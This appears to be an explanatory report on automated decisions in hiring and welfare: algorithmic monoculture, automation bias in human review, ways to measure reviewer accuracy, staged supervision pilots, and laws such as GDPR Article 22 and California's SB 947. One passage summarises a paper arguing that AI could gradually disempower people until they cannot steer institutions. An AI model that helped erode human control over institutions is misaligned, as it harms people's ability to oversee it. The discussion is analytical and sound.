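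In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten models from different companies to choose between the same pairs of invented applicants. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a program for predicting text into one that follows instructions. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other applicant. If the models had chosen at random, about 1% of applicants would have been excluded. The actual share was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after it.

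Much of the increase probably reflects better judgement. The post-trained models gave more weight to how well a person's skills and past jobs matched the vacancy, and one applicant in each pair had to be rejected. But merit can't explain why older applicants were excluded more often (20.1%) than younger ones (14.5%), because the researchers gave the same profile different graduation dates. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants during post-training. All ten are fairly small models that anyone can download, so larger commercial ones might behave differently.

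#### A better algorithm and worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring even if it is more accurate than any employer's own judgement. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is suitable, and chance determines which firm chooses first. Each firm's manager ranks the suitable candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The shared algorithm does slightly better, with 52%, 30% and 18%.

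If both firms rely on their managers, the first firm hires her half the time. When it doesn't, the second firm hires her if its manager ranked her first (50%) or ranked her second behind the person the first firm has just taken (15%). The chance that one of the firms hires her is

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.15) = 0.825.

If both firms use the software, they lose the second opinion that the second manager provided. One of them hires her unless the software ranks her last, so her chance of being hired is 0.82. Yet each firm does better by using the software, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it.

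The loss here is only half a percentage point, and there is a limit to how large it can get. Hedden and Raghavan cite a proof that, when firms freely choose their rankings, the best possible total quality is at most twice what the firms achieve. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that, in its model of a hiring market, monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. These results concern the total quality of hires, so they are reassuring for employers but don't show how the remaining errors fall on individual applicants.

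### Who can contest a result?

Many of the people in the earlier cases were in a poor position to contest the decisions. Some had dementia, and others needed payslips from a job they had left five years before. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examined eight systems that predict people's futures, including their job performance and risk of dropping out of school. None seemed to offer a satisfactory way to contest a result. A person would need an explanation, access to her data, and someone able to correct the decision. Providing all this costs money, which reduces the savings that made the software attractive.

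Human decisions are hard to contest too. Americans, for example, wait a long time for social security hearings. A manager who leaves a paper application unread doesn't explain herself to anyone, and an applicant with dementia would also struggle to appeal against an official's decision.

Automation leaves more errors uncorrected when an agency makes more decisions without hearing more appeals. Suppose an agency's officers open 20,000 cases a year, 5% of them wrongly, and it can hear 1,000 appeals. Everyone wrongly pursued can then have a hearing. If software opens 200,000 cases with the same error rate, 10,000 people need those 1,000 hearings. MiDAS and Robodebt both let agencies pursue many more people than before.

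An agency could protect the people affected by automated decisions by spending some of what it saves through automation on appeals, or by opening only as many cases as it can hear. Their weak position is therefore a reason to expect more harm from automation mainly where the agency does neither.

### Mistakes that nobody inside notices

An official who refuses the same kind of claim 50 times may begin to question the rule. If no official reads the claims, the agency must rely on complaints or audits to find its mistakes, and Robodebt lasted for more than four years despite both. It is also harder to establish who is responsible, because an employer and its software vendor can blame each other.

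Some hiring errors go unnoticed because an employer sees how the people it hires perform but never learns how those it rejected would have done. Suppose graduates of one college succeed in a job 60% of the time and graduates of another 50%. After five hires from each, there is about a 26% chance that the better college has the worse record. If one program keeps a single record for every employer, they may all stop hiring from the better college and never discover the mistake, whereas if ten employers keep separate records, some will almost certainly continue hiring from it.

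Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture to be that pooling records can make it harder to learn which option is better. In their simulations, groups with separate records identified the better of two options more reliably than a group that pooled all its records. A program can solve this problem by giving extra credit to kinds of applicants on whom it has little data. But each employer wants the best person now and has little reason to take a chance on such applicants for the benefit of later employers.

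#### Records that someone can check

The best argument for automated decisions is that software leaves records of how it decided, which people mostly don't. The pymetrics researchers had 495 models judge the same 939 applicants, which nobody could have asked 495 managers to do. A manager who rejected someone last spring may not remember why, and reviewing the application again can't reproduce the original judgment.

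Auditors can still miss a disparity if they combine results from different jobs. Suppose software recommends 80 of 100 Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 40 of 100 for office jobs, while it recommends 60 of 100 White applicants for each. The overall recommendation rate is 60% for both groups, but for office jobs the rate for Black applicants is only 0.67 times the rate for White applicants, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

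Overall figures hid differences between positions at pymetrics. The company's own researchers had found no difference between groups large enough to prompt scrutiny, and across all jobs the selection rate for Black applicants was 90% of that for White applicants. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the four-fifths rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on recruitment software, reports a similar result from an audit of a partly automated public employment system, where equal totals across about 497,000 records hid differences by age and salary.

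Outsiders also need permission to examine the software. The pymetrics study was possible only because the company handed over its data and gave up any right to veto the findings. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results may discourage other vendors from doing the same. Derek Mobley's lawyers could not get Workday's bias tests even in a federal lawsuit. So software is easier to correct than a department of officials if an independent person can test it, but probably harder if only the vendor can.

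### Officials who could say no

Before Dutch traffic fines were automated, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning. Officials can also refuse to carry out an order they think is unlawful, so a government that needs thousands of them to carry it out depends on enough of them agreeing. If the government uses software instead, the software applies the unlawful rule to everyone from the first day.

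*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a much broader version of this argument. Governments and companies have always needed people to do their work, which gives workers some influence over them. As AI takes over the work, that influence could shrink until people can no longer steer the institutions they depend on. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe even without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI.

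*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar accounts, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. A society in that much trouble might not be able to keep developing AI at the same pace. But the concern about a benefits office doesn't depend on the larger forecast, because an official who no longer handles claims can't refuse to apply an unlawful rule to them.

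Discretion also lets officials do harm. Dutch student grant officers, for example, used it to give a girl less than a boy. Suppose officials all handle the same number of claims, and one in ten refuses to apply an unlawful rule. A tenth of claimants then escape the rule. But if the rule is fair and one in ten officials ignores it out of prejudice, a tenth of claimants suffer. Whether discretion protects people overall depends on how often the rule is worse than the judgement of the officials who depart from it.

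Involving officials doesn't guarantee leniency. In the Dutch childcare scandal, officials demanded a whole year's benefit back over small shortfalls. People protect against a bad rule only if they are willing to depart from it and their managers let them.

### How well do people decide?

People can be very inconsistent. Approval rates differed widely among American asylum adjudicators and among Australian care assessors. Even Wang and colleagues, who oppose much predictive software, describe human judgement as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary. An applicant who fails because she got the stricter official suffers as real a wrong as one who fails because of a coding error. The wrong done by the stricter official is also harder to see, because each decision can look reasonable on its own.

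#### Matched applications

Kline, Rose and Walters also measured discrimination in an experiment. Between October 2019 and April 2021, they sent otherwise comparable applications to real vacancies, varying details such as the name, and recorded which employers got in touch. Bone and colleagues report that employers were 2.1% less likely to call back applicants with distinctively Black names. This probably means percentage points, since the callback rates were between 23% and 25%.

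If so, applicants with Black names would get about 23 callbacks for every 25 that equally qualified applicants with White names got. That ratio is 0.92, so the companies as a group would pass the four-fifths rule while discriminating. In recent language models, the gaps between Black and White names are about the same size but mostly favor Black names.

The discrimination was concentrated in certain companies, with 21% of firms accounting for 46% of the racial bias, according to the 2022 paper by Bommasani and colleagues. This gives applicants some protection, because someone treated unfairly by one company may do better at another. If every company used the same screening program, and its bias equaled the current average, the total number of lost callbacks might not change, but applicants would have no fairer company to try. On the other hand, replacing managers at the most biased fifth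 of companies with a less biased program would probably help Black applicants considerably.

Some of these employers used screening software themselves, so the results don't measure purely human judgement.

#### An AI that interviews and a person who decides

The strongest evidence for automation comes from *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), which reports an experiment in the Philippines with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs. The firm randomly assigned about 54,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or a voice program based on a language model, and gave another group the choice. The program followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI.

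| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who got a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Interviews that covered enough of the required topics | 39% | 42% |
| Surveyed applicants who reported gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

Applicants whom the AI interviewed were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to still be in it after a month. The firm's own recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. A later version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), found that the extra hires did not lower productivity. The researchers think the AI's main advantage is that it questions everyone in a similar way, whereas recruiters differ from one another.

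When applicants could choose between an AI and a human interviewer, 78% picked the AI. Those who did had lower test scores on average, so they may have expected a person to judge them more harshly. But about 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical problems.

A human recruiter made every hiring decision in this experiment, after reviewing the interview and a standardised test. The AI supported these decisions by collecting information and rejected nobody, so the results can't show that an unsupervised AI would choose well. They show that people may decide better when software does part of the work, which counts against treating "human" and "automated" as the only two options. The study covers one firm and one kind of job. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.

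### Should software predict people's futures at all?

Wang and colleagues go beyond the question of whether software or people make more mistakes. They object to predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The term covers a model that predicts which applicants will be good employees, but not Robodebt or MiDAS, which applied fixed rules.

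They make seven criticisms of such systems, and several are easy to see in hiring:

- An employer wants good colleagues, but a model can only learn to predict something the employer has measured, such as sales or staying for a year.
- It learns from people the employer hired, who may differ from those now applying.
- Applicants adapt, for instance by filling their CVs with words from the job advert.
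- People's lives are hard to predict. HireVue, a large hiring vendor, reported accuracy scores between 0.68 and 0.81. On this scale, a score of 0.68 means that if the model compares one good and one poor performer, it ranks the good one higher 68% of the time, and a coin toss would score 0.5.

The other three are that a correct prediction may not lead to a good decision, that a model can't be equally fair to all groups by every reasonable measure, and that people have no adequate way to contest results. Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for all seven in each of their eight systems. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to justify them before anyone uses them. However, "partial" evidence is a weak standard, because it includes findings about similar systems and the researchers' own analysis.

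Kleinberg and others had already argued that some decisions require only a prediction, just as a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain. Wang and colleagues answer that they have found no real policy problem of this kind. For example, a model may correctly predict that a student will leave school, but if she is leaving because her family is moving to another city, extra tuition won't keep her there.

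Most criticisms of automated decisions also apply to human ones. A manager reading a CV is also predicting job performance, from the same thin evidence and with no record of the people she rejected. Wang and colleagues partly accept this, saying that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. But they also suggest alternatives, such as a lottery among all applicants who meet a minimum standard. A lottery would also make repeated exclusion rare. If ten employers each picked half of their qualified applicants at random, only about one in 1,000 qualified people who applied to all ten would be rejected by every one.

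*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) treats automated decision systems as interventions in people's lives as well as predictions. By that standard, a hiring model would have to improve outcomes for applicants and employers as well as score accurately. Zezulka and Genin (2025) argue that when predictions help to distribute social goods, people must be able to accept them as plausible reasons in public debate. The distance between a family's home and its nursery might predict mistakes in a benefit claim, but few people would accept it as a reason to withhold the family's money.

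### When the risk is higher

Whether software or people are riskier depends on how long errors last as well as how often they occur. Suppose officials get 8% of 100,000 decisions wrong, and each mistake lasts three months before someone corrects it. The people affected then spend a total of 24,000 months with the wrong result. If software gets only 4% wrong but its mistakes last a year, the total is twice as high, at 48,000 months. If the agency corrects the software's mistakes within two months, the total falls to 8,000 months or less, and the software is much safer than the officials.

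| Reason to expect more harm from software | Strongest when | Weakest when |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes hit the same people | Employers use one vendor or similar models, or everyone who qualifies is entitled to the benefit | Employers judge applicants in different ways |
| People can't contest the result | The agency opens many more cases but hears no more appeals | The agency expands appeals and waits for them before acting |
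| Mistakes last longer | Only the vendor or the agency can test the system | Independent auditors can rerun cases and check each job or group |
| Nobody can refuse or make an exception | The rule is unlawful or ignores common circumstances | The rule is sound and officials have a record of bias |

The argument that automated decisions are high-risk is strongest when one agency controls a payment that people live on, stops it immediately and can't keep up with the appeals. Unlike a rejected job applicant, who can try another employer, a claimant has no competing agency to turn to. The argument is weak for software like the AI interviewer in the Philippines, which treated applicants more consistently than recruiters did and left the decision to a person who could review the interview.

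## Does adding a human reviewer prevent the harm?

The recruiters in the Philippine experiment formed their own judgement after software had collected the information. An official who reviews a finished result has a harder job, because she has to notice when the software is wrong. Officials sometimes catch these errors, but 44% of the Michigan fraud findings that involved staff were still wrong.

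### Why people go along with the computer

Automation bias can make a reviewer accept a wrong result despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the software did not flag it. *Computer Says No* (2021) describes this bias as a mental shortcut in which people rely on the output instead of looking for more information. The shortcut is often reasonable. An official who has checked 200 results and found no mistakes has little reason to spend half an hour on the next one.

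Accurate software is therefore hard to supervise, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) warned its workshop participants. If one result in 500 is wrong and an official reviews 50 a day, she sees a mistake about once every two weeks. But the rarity of errors can't explain what happened in Michigan, where wrong findings were common.

Working conditions also affect how well human review works. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research suggesting that people rely more on software when they are short of time or the task is complex. Automation can add to the time pressure, because an agency that opens ten times as many cases is unlikely to hire ten times as many officials. Reviewers may also lack information. Dutch benefits officials, for example, never saw the risk score or the reason for it, so they couldn't question either.

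Disagreeing with the software can also be more work for a reviewer than agreeing. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses a tool called Avola, whose entry in a public register stresses that caseworkers have the final say. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the entry doesn't describe caseworkers' working conditions. They might be short of time, and might have to justify any departure from the tool's recommendation in a report that quality-control staff then check. If agreeing takes five minutes and disagreeing takes 45, for example, an official falls eight cases behind each time she disagrees.

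Officials also lose skills they no longer use. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) draws on older research showing that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and erode people's skills. An official who has spent five years only confirming automated results may have forgotten how to calculate a benefit from payslips, and a newer colleague may never have learned.

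### A biased program and 528 reviewers

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct a biased hiring program. The researchers recruited 575 people in the United States through an online panel, and 528 provided usable data. Each participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. Participants chose once without help and then three times with recommendations from a simulated AI, which favoured one group in some rounds. The researchers analysed 1,526 of these choices.

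| Recommendations for well-paid jobs | How often participants chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One White candidate and one other | 49% |
| Favoured White candidates 74% of the time | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 90% |
| No White candidates | 9% |

In some conditions, participants followed recommendations even when they thought the recommendations were poor, and hiring experience made no detectable difference. Professional recruiters may not do better, since *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research suggesting that even experienced recruiters who distrust AI may accept its inconsistent advice.

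The 90% figure doesn't show whether participants would have accepted the unsuitable candidate on the program's advice, because the program never recommended that candidate. Participants had to pick three of four roughly equal candidates, so they needed some way to break a tie, and following the program didn't mean hiring anyone worse.

A person who reviews one case at a time can miss a pattern across cases. Someone who sees a hiring program recommend two White candidates for one job can't tell whether it always does so. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) therefore proposes several layers of oversight. In its example, software transcribes job interviews less accurately for some applicants. The person handling an application can ignore the software's rating and judge the applicant herself, while a second group monitors the whole system and can switch the rating off.

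### Dutch civil servants who ignored the score

An experiment with civil servants found no automation bias. In February 2021, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked 1,345 Dutch civil servants to imagine sitting on a school board that had to let one of three teachers go. They saw a short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her performance. One group was told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other was told that human experts had. Both were told that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score always had the most favorable written evaluation.

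Few civil servants followed the score. About 8% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from experts, and under 5% did when it came from an algorithm. The childcare benefits scandal probably made them warier than usual, since the survey took place weeks after the government resigned over it and a third of the participants mentioned it when giving an example of a public body using an algorithm. But two earlier experiments with 1,509 members of the public, run before the scandal reached its peak, found almost no difference between the algorithm (11.1%) and the experts (10.5%).

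The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the civil servants had contrary evidence next to the score and Wilson's participants had none. Many real cases fall in between, where the evidence exists but the official has to ask for it.

Results also vary widely in other experiments. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong advice from an algorithm in 9% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Community health workers in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) followed 58.7% of a chatbot's incorrect answers, even in clear-cut cases.

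People can trust a model's advice more when it comes with supporting material. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model's help. But when the model's wrong advice came with a source that seemed to support it, the share of physicians who resisted it fell from 92% to 35%. Their answers still improved overall, so a reviewer can be useful even while trusting the model too much.

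### Can a review rule protect a bad system?

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that most of the evidence shows people can't provide the oversight these policies call for. For instance, London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

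He also thinks the policies do harm by making flawed software look safe enough to use and shifting the blame to junior staff. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

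Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green also argues that there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and that if the score does change sentences, the court's worries about its accuracy remain.

Green would keep the reviewers, but he wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable and to test whether people can supervise it, first with volunteers and then with staff. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before an agency could use the software.

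There are good replies to parts of Green's argument. Green himself cites a study in which staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a child welfare tool's errors. Much of his evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a reviewer can't settle by checking a document. A benefits official doesn't need to predict better than the software if dated payslips show that a claimant earned nothing in a given month.

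Institutional approval can also create false confidence. An Australian cabinet committee approved Robodebt based on a proposal that didn't mention averaging. A published report and a trial with staff would have made the averaging harder to hide, but Green's method, like human review, depends on someone giving an honest account of the system. His argument is most persuasive for software that nobody should be using. Better reviewers would have reduced the number of false debts under Robodebt, but also made an unlawful scheme easier to defend.

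### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs time, information, competence and authority, and she needs to know that changing a result won't count against her in her targets or her career. The information has to include the original evidence, such as the payslips or the driver's message. The software's explanation is a poor substitute, because explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more in studies that Green cites. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends building competence by training reviewers on cases where the software is known to be wrong.

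Each of the five conditions can fail separately. If each holds in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all five hold in only about 33% of cases (0.8^5). If the reviewer never has the authority, as with Australia's aged care tool, the other four conditions make no difference.

Green reports that people can do better when they reach a preliminary decision before they see the software's. This takes up much of the time the software was supposed to save, so an agency might reserve it for serious decisions, such as stopping someone's income. *Computer Says No* adds that people examine decisions more thoroughly when they feel accountable for them.

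Requiring written reasons can make reviewers accountable, but requiring them only when a reviewer disagrees with the system's recommendation discourages disagreement. Dropping the requirement would also be risky. According to Green, American judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. An agency could instead require reasons for every disagreement and for a random sample of agreements.

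### Measuring whether review works

The override rate, the share of results that reviewers change, is the easiest thing to count, but it is of very little use on its own. Three reviewers who each handle 1,000 cases and change 20 results all have an override rate of 2%, whether or not their changes are correct.

| | Software errors | Errors corrected | Correct results changed | Wrong decisions left |
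|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 20 | 19 | 1 | 2 |
| Second reviewer | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Third reviewer | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

All three have an override rate of 2%. The first is excellent, the second misses nine errors out of ten, and the third makes the decisions worse. If *e* is the software's error rate, *c* the share of errors a reviewer corrects and *w* the share of correct results she wrongly changes, her override rate is

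*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *w*.

The agency needs to know *e*, *c* and *w*, but it can't work them out from the override rate. Some official guidance nevertheless treats frequent agreement between reviewer and system as a sign that decisions are really automated. An agency that sets its reviewers a minimum override rate could end up with many reviewers like the third.

The agency can measure *c* by planting files with a known wrong result among a reviewer's ordinary cases and counting how many she corrects. If she corrects 30 of 50, her true rate is probably between about 45% and 75%. The agency can measure *w* in the same way by planting files with correct results. It should use closed or invented cases, so that no real person suffers if she misses an error, and vary the errors so that reviewers don't learn to recognise the tests.

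To estimate *e*, a second official can decide a random sample of cases from the original documents, without seeing the software's or the first reviewer's conclusions. If she disagrees with the software in 50 of 500 cases and with the final decisions in 40, review has removed only about a fifth of the apparent errors. A third official should settle the disagreements, because the second can be wrong too. Repeating the decisions this way also finds kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. It would not have exposed Robodebt if the second official had also used averaged income, because she and the software would have calculated the same false debt.

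### Review before the decision or an appeal after it

Appeals are much cheaper than reviewing every case. They also let people supply facts that aren't in the file. Uber's fraud team could hardly have learned such facts without contacting the driver. But Green points out that under a right to human review after the decision, people must ask for help once the harm has begun, and many don't know how or can't afford to.

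Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims and 1,000 of the refusals are wrong. If officials review every refusal before it takes effect and correct 40% of the errors, 400 people are helped before they lose any money. At half an hour per case, the reviews take 5,000 hours. If the agency relies on appeals instead and 5% of the wrongly refused people appeal, only 45 get their money even if 90% of those 50 appeals succeed. If another 50 people appeal without good grounds and each appeal takes three hours, the agency spends 300 hours on the 100 appeals.

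Appeals take less than seven hours for each error corrected, compared with 12.5 for advance review, but they leave 955 people with the wrong result instead of 600. About 44% of the people wrongly refused would have to appeal for appeals to help as many people as advance review does. In Australian aged care, probably fewer than 1% of the people assessed asked for a review, though not everyone assessed had a reason to.

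An agency could contact people before it refuses them and keep appeals for the cases that still go wrong. The official who hears an appeal should start from the evidence, because she is as prone to automation bias as the first reviewer.

### Loosening supervision in stages

Utah is testing a way to reduce supervision gradually. Since October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews prescriptions after they are issued, up to the 500th patient. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

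If the AI makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases, there is about a 37% chance that it makes none in the first 100 cases, and less than a 1% chance that it makes none in 500. The first stage could therefore easily miss a problem that the second would probably reveal, provided the physicians recognise the mistakes. An agency copying this method should also set an error rate above which it returns to full review.

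The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and binds the company to its safety plan. The company can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm, and any change to the plan needs the written agreement of all parties. HMRC, by contrast, simply reordered its travel checks when it ran short of experienced staff. Acne is also a lower-risk place to start than benefits, because a patient with the wrong cream can usually see a doctor, while a family that loses its benefit may be unable to pay the rent.

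### Automating only the approvals

An earlier Utah pilot lets software approve prescription renewals but not refuse them. The AI sends a prescription straight to the pharmacy if it finds no problem and passes the case to a clinician if it does, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an account by the law firm Dinsmore. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before they go to the pharmacy, and later check a random sample of about 10%.

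A benefits agency could work the same way. Suppose it receives 100,000 claims a year, software approves 70,000 and officials decide the other 30,000, so that no one loses an income without a person having considered the case. At 45 minutes per claim, the officials' share takes 22,500 hours, which is the work of about 15 full-time officials. Deciding every claim by hand would take 50.

The software will also approve some claims it shouldn't. If 1% of the approvals are wrong, 700 people get money they aren't entitled to. If the agency reclaims it two years later, they are in much the same position as the Dutch parents. The agency should therefore check a sample of approvals early and not demand repayment from people who gave it accurate information.

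People whose claims go to officials may wait weeks for money that others get at once, and they will often be people with irregular work or complicated families. The agency could pay them provisionally while they wait, at the risk of losing some of the money.

Officials may also grow suspicious of the claims they review, because they know the software approved none of them. If the agency mixed in, without marking them, 3,000 randomly chosen claims that the software would have approved, officials would have 2,250 more hours of work. This would keep them in practice with ordinary cases and give the agency a random sample of the software's approvals for officials to decide independently.

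The method suits benefits that everyone who qualifies can receive. It doesn't work for aged care funding, because awarding someone level 3 also means refusing them level 4. It doesn't work for hiring either, because an employer that automatically gives one applicant the last interview slot also automatically rejects the rest.

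## What does the law require, and is it followed?

Utah's prescription pilots run under agreements between the state and particular companies. Most employers and agencies face only general laws, which restrict what software may decide alone, give people a right to an explanation, require tests, or forbid discriminatory results. These laws often fail because nobody outside the organisation knows what the software did.

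### Limits on decisions that software makes alone

The broadest limit is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU privacy law that the Uber drivers relied on. The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) sets out three conditions for it to apply:

- there is a decision about a person;
- the decision rests solely on automated processing;
- it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way.

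The EU Court of Justice treats Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. The article applies whether the software follows fixed rules or uses AI. The GDPR's preamble gives automatic rejection in online recruitment as an example of a decision the article covers.

The ban has three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests, or if she explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

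For public agencies, the exception for decisions authorised by law matters most. A parliament that wants cameras and computers to issue traffic fines can pass a law allowing it, so Article 22 gives limited protection against a bad rule chosen by a legislature. Employers have to use the other two exceptions, necessity and consent. An employer with 40,000 applicants has a better argument that automation is necessary than one with 40. Consent is doubtful in either case, because an applicant who must agree or withdraw has little choice.

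#### When a score is already the decision

The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman in Germany after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score but refused to disclose what went into it, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its clients made the decisions. Workday makes a similar argument about its customers.

The court disagreed and held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because, according to the German judges who referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Otherwise, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, since the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency, which understood it, would not have counted as having made a decision.

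The ruling could apply to hiring scores too. Suppose two employers buy the same score. One rejects 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants, and the other rejects 70. At the first employer, the vendor's score probably already counts as the decision. The second case is harder to judge, because the court said only that the client must draw "strongly" on the score and gave no percentage. An applicant would also need the employer's figures to argue that the score was the decision.

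The same reasoning might cover some fraud flags. In the Dutch childcare system, a high risk score delayed a family's payment before any official opened the file. Under the GDPR's preamble, a decision "may include a measure", which seems wide enough to cover withholding money, although the government could have argued that national law authorised it. SCHUFA could make a similar argument, because the court left German judges to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

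#### Britain and Brussels

Britain inherited Article 22 and relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now generally let software make significant decisions alone if they inform people, let them comment and contest the result, and offer human intervention. The stricter rule remains for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An employer that once needed one of three grounds before automating a rejection now mostly needs a procedure for people who object afterwards, which weakens protection if few people object.

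The European Commission proposed loosening the EU's version, Article 22 of the GDPR, in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would stop treating automated decisions as prohibited except in limited cases. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, member states moved away from the idea in their first draft compromise. They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Article 22 stays as it is until those talks produce a law.

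By contrast, the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account, even if the worker has consented to automated decisions. It also covers the self-employed. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. The directive would have forbidden Uber's old automatic blocks, but a company could still formally comply by having an employee approve each block in a few seconds. Courts would then have to ask for evidence of the review, as the Amsterdam court did.

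### California's "No Robo Bosses" law

California's Senate Bill 947 is a narrower law about discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, along with three other laws on AI at work, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). It takes effect on 1 July 2027. The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, has two levels:

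- An employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone.
- If an employer relies *primarily* on the system's output, a person has to corroborate the decision. If she can't, or if she finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

An employer that relied primarily on software must also tell the worker so in writing when it informs her of the decision. The notice must name someone she can contact and explain that she can ask for a description of the data about her.

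The law defines neither "solely" nor "primarily". *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, had already pointed out this problem in an earlier bill. The missing definitions matter because the employer is the first to judge how much it relied on the software. A manager who believes she mostly trusted her own impression won't send a notice, and the worker may never learn that software was involved. But if a case reaches the authorities and they show that the employer used an automated system to discipline someone, the employer has to prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

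#### What changed before the governor signed

The bill lost several protections in its last months. *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes its June 2026 version.

| | June 2026 version | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Human check | An independent investigation | Corroboration, which may use the software's own data |
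| What the worker can get | A copy of her data, the output and the vendor's name | A description of her data |
| Predicting workers' behaviour | Banned as a basis for employment decisions | Banned as a way to punish workers for using their rights |

The weaker human check could make a large difference, for example to the warehouse worker whose scanner broke during her shift. A reviewer who looks only at the software's data will find 700 items in eight hours and corroborate the warning. The reviewer would learn about the broken scanner by talking to the worker or a supervisor, but the law only allows this and doesn't require it.

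The change from "workers" to "employees" probably excludes most Uber and Lyft drivers, whom California treats as independent contractors. Both companies had opposed the bill. The restrictions on discipline and dismissal don't help job applicants either. Yet in a survey by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, 43% of respondents said their organisations used AI in personnel work, most often for recruiting (51%), according to SHRM's *California Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Talking Points*.

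#### The penalty and the price of complying

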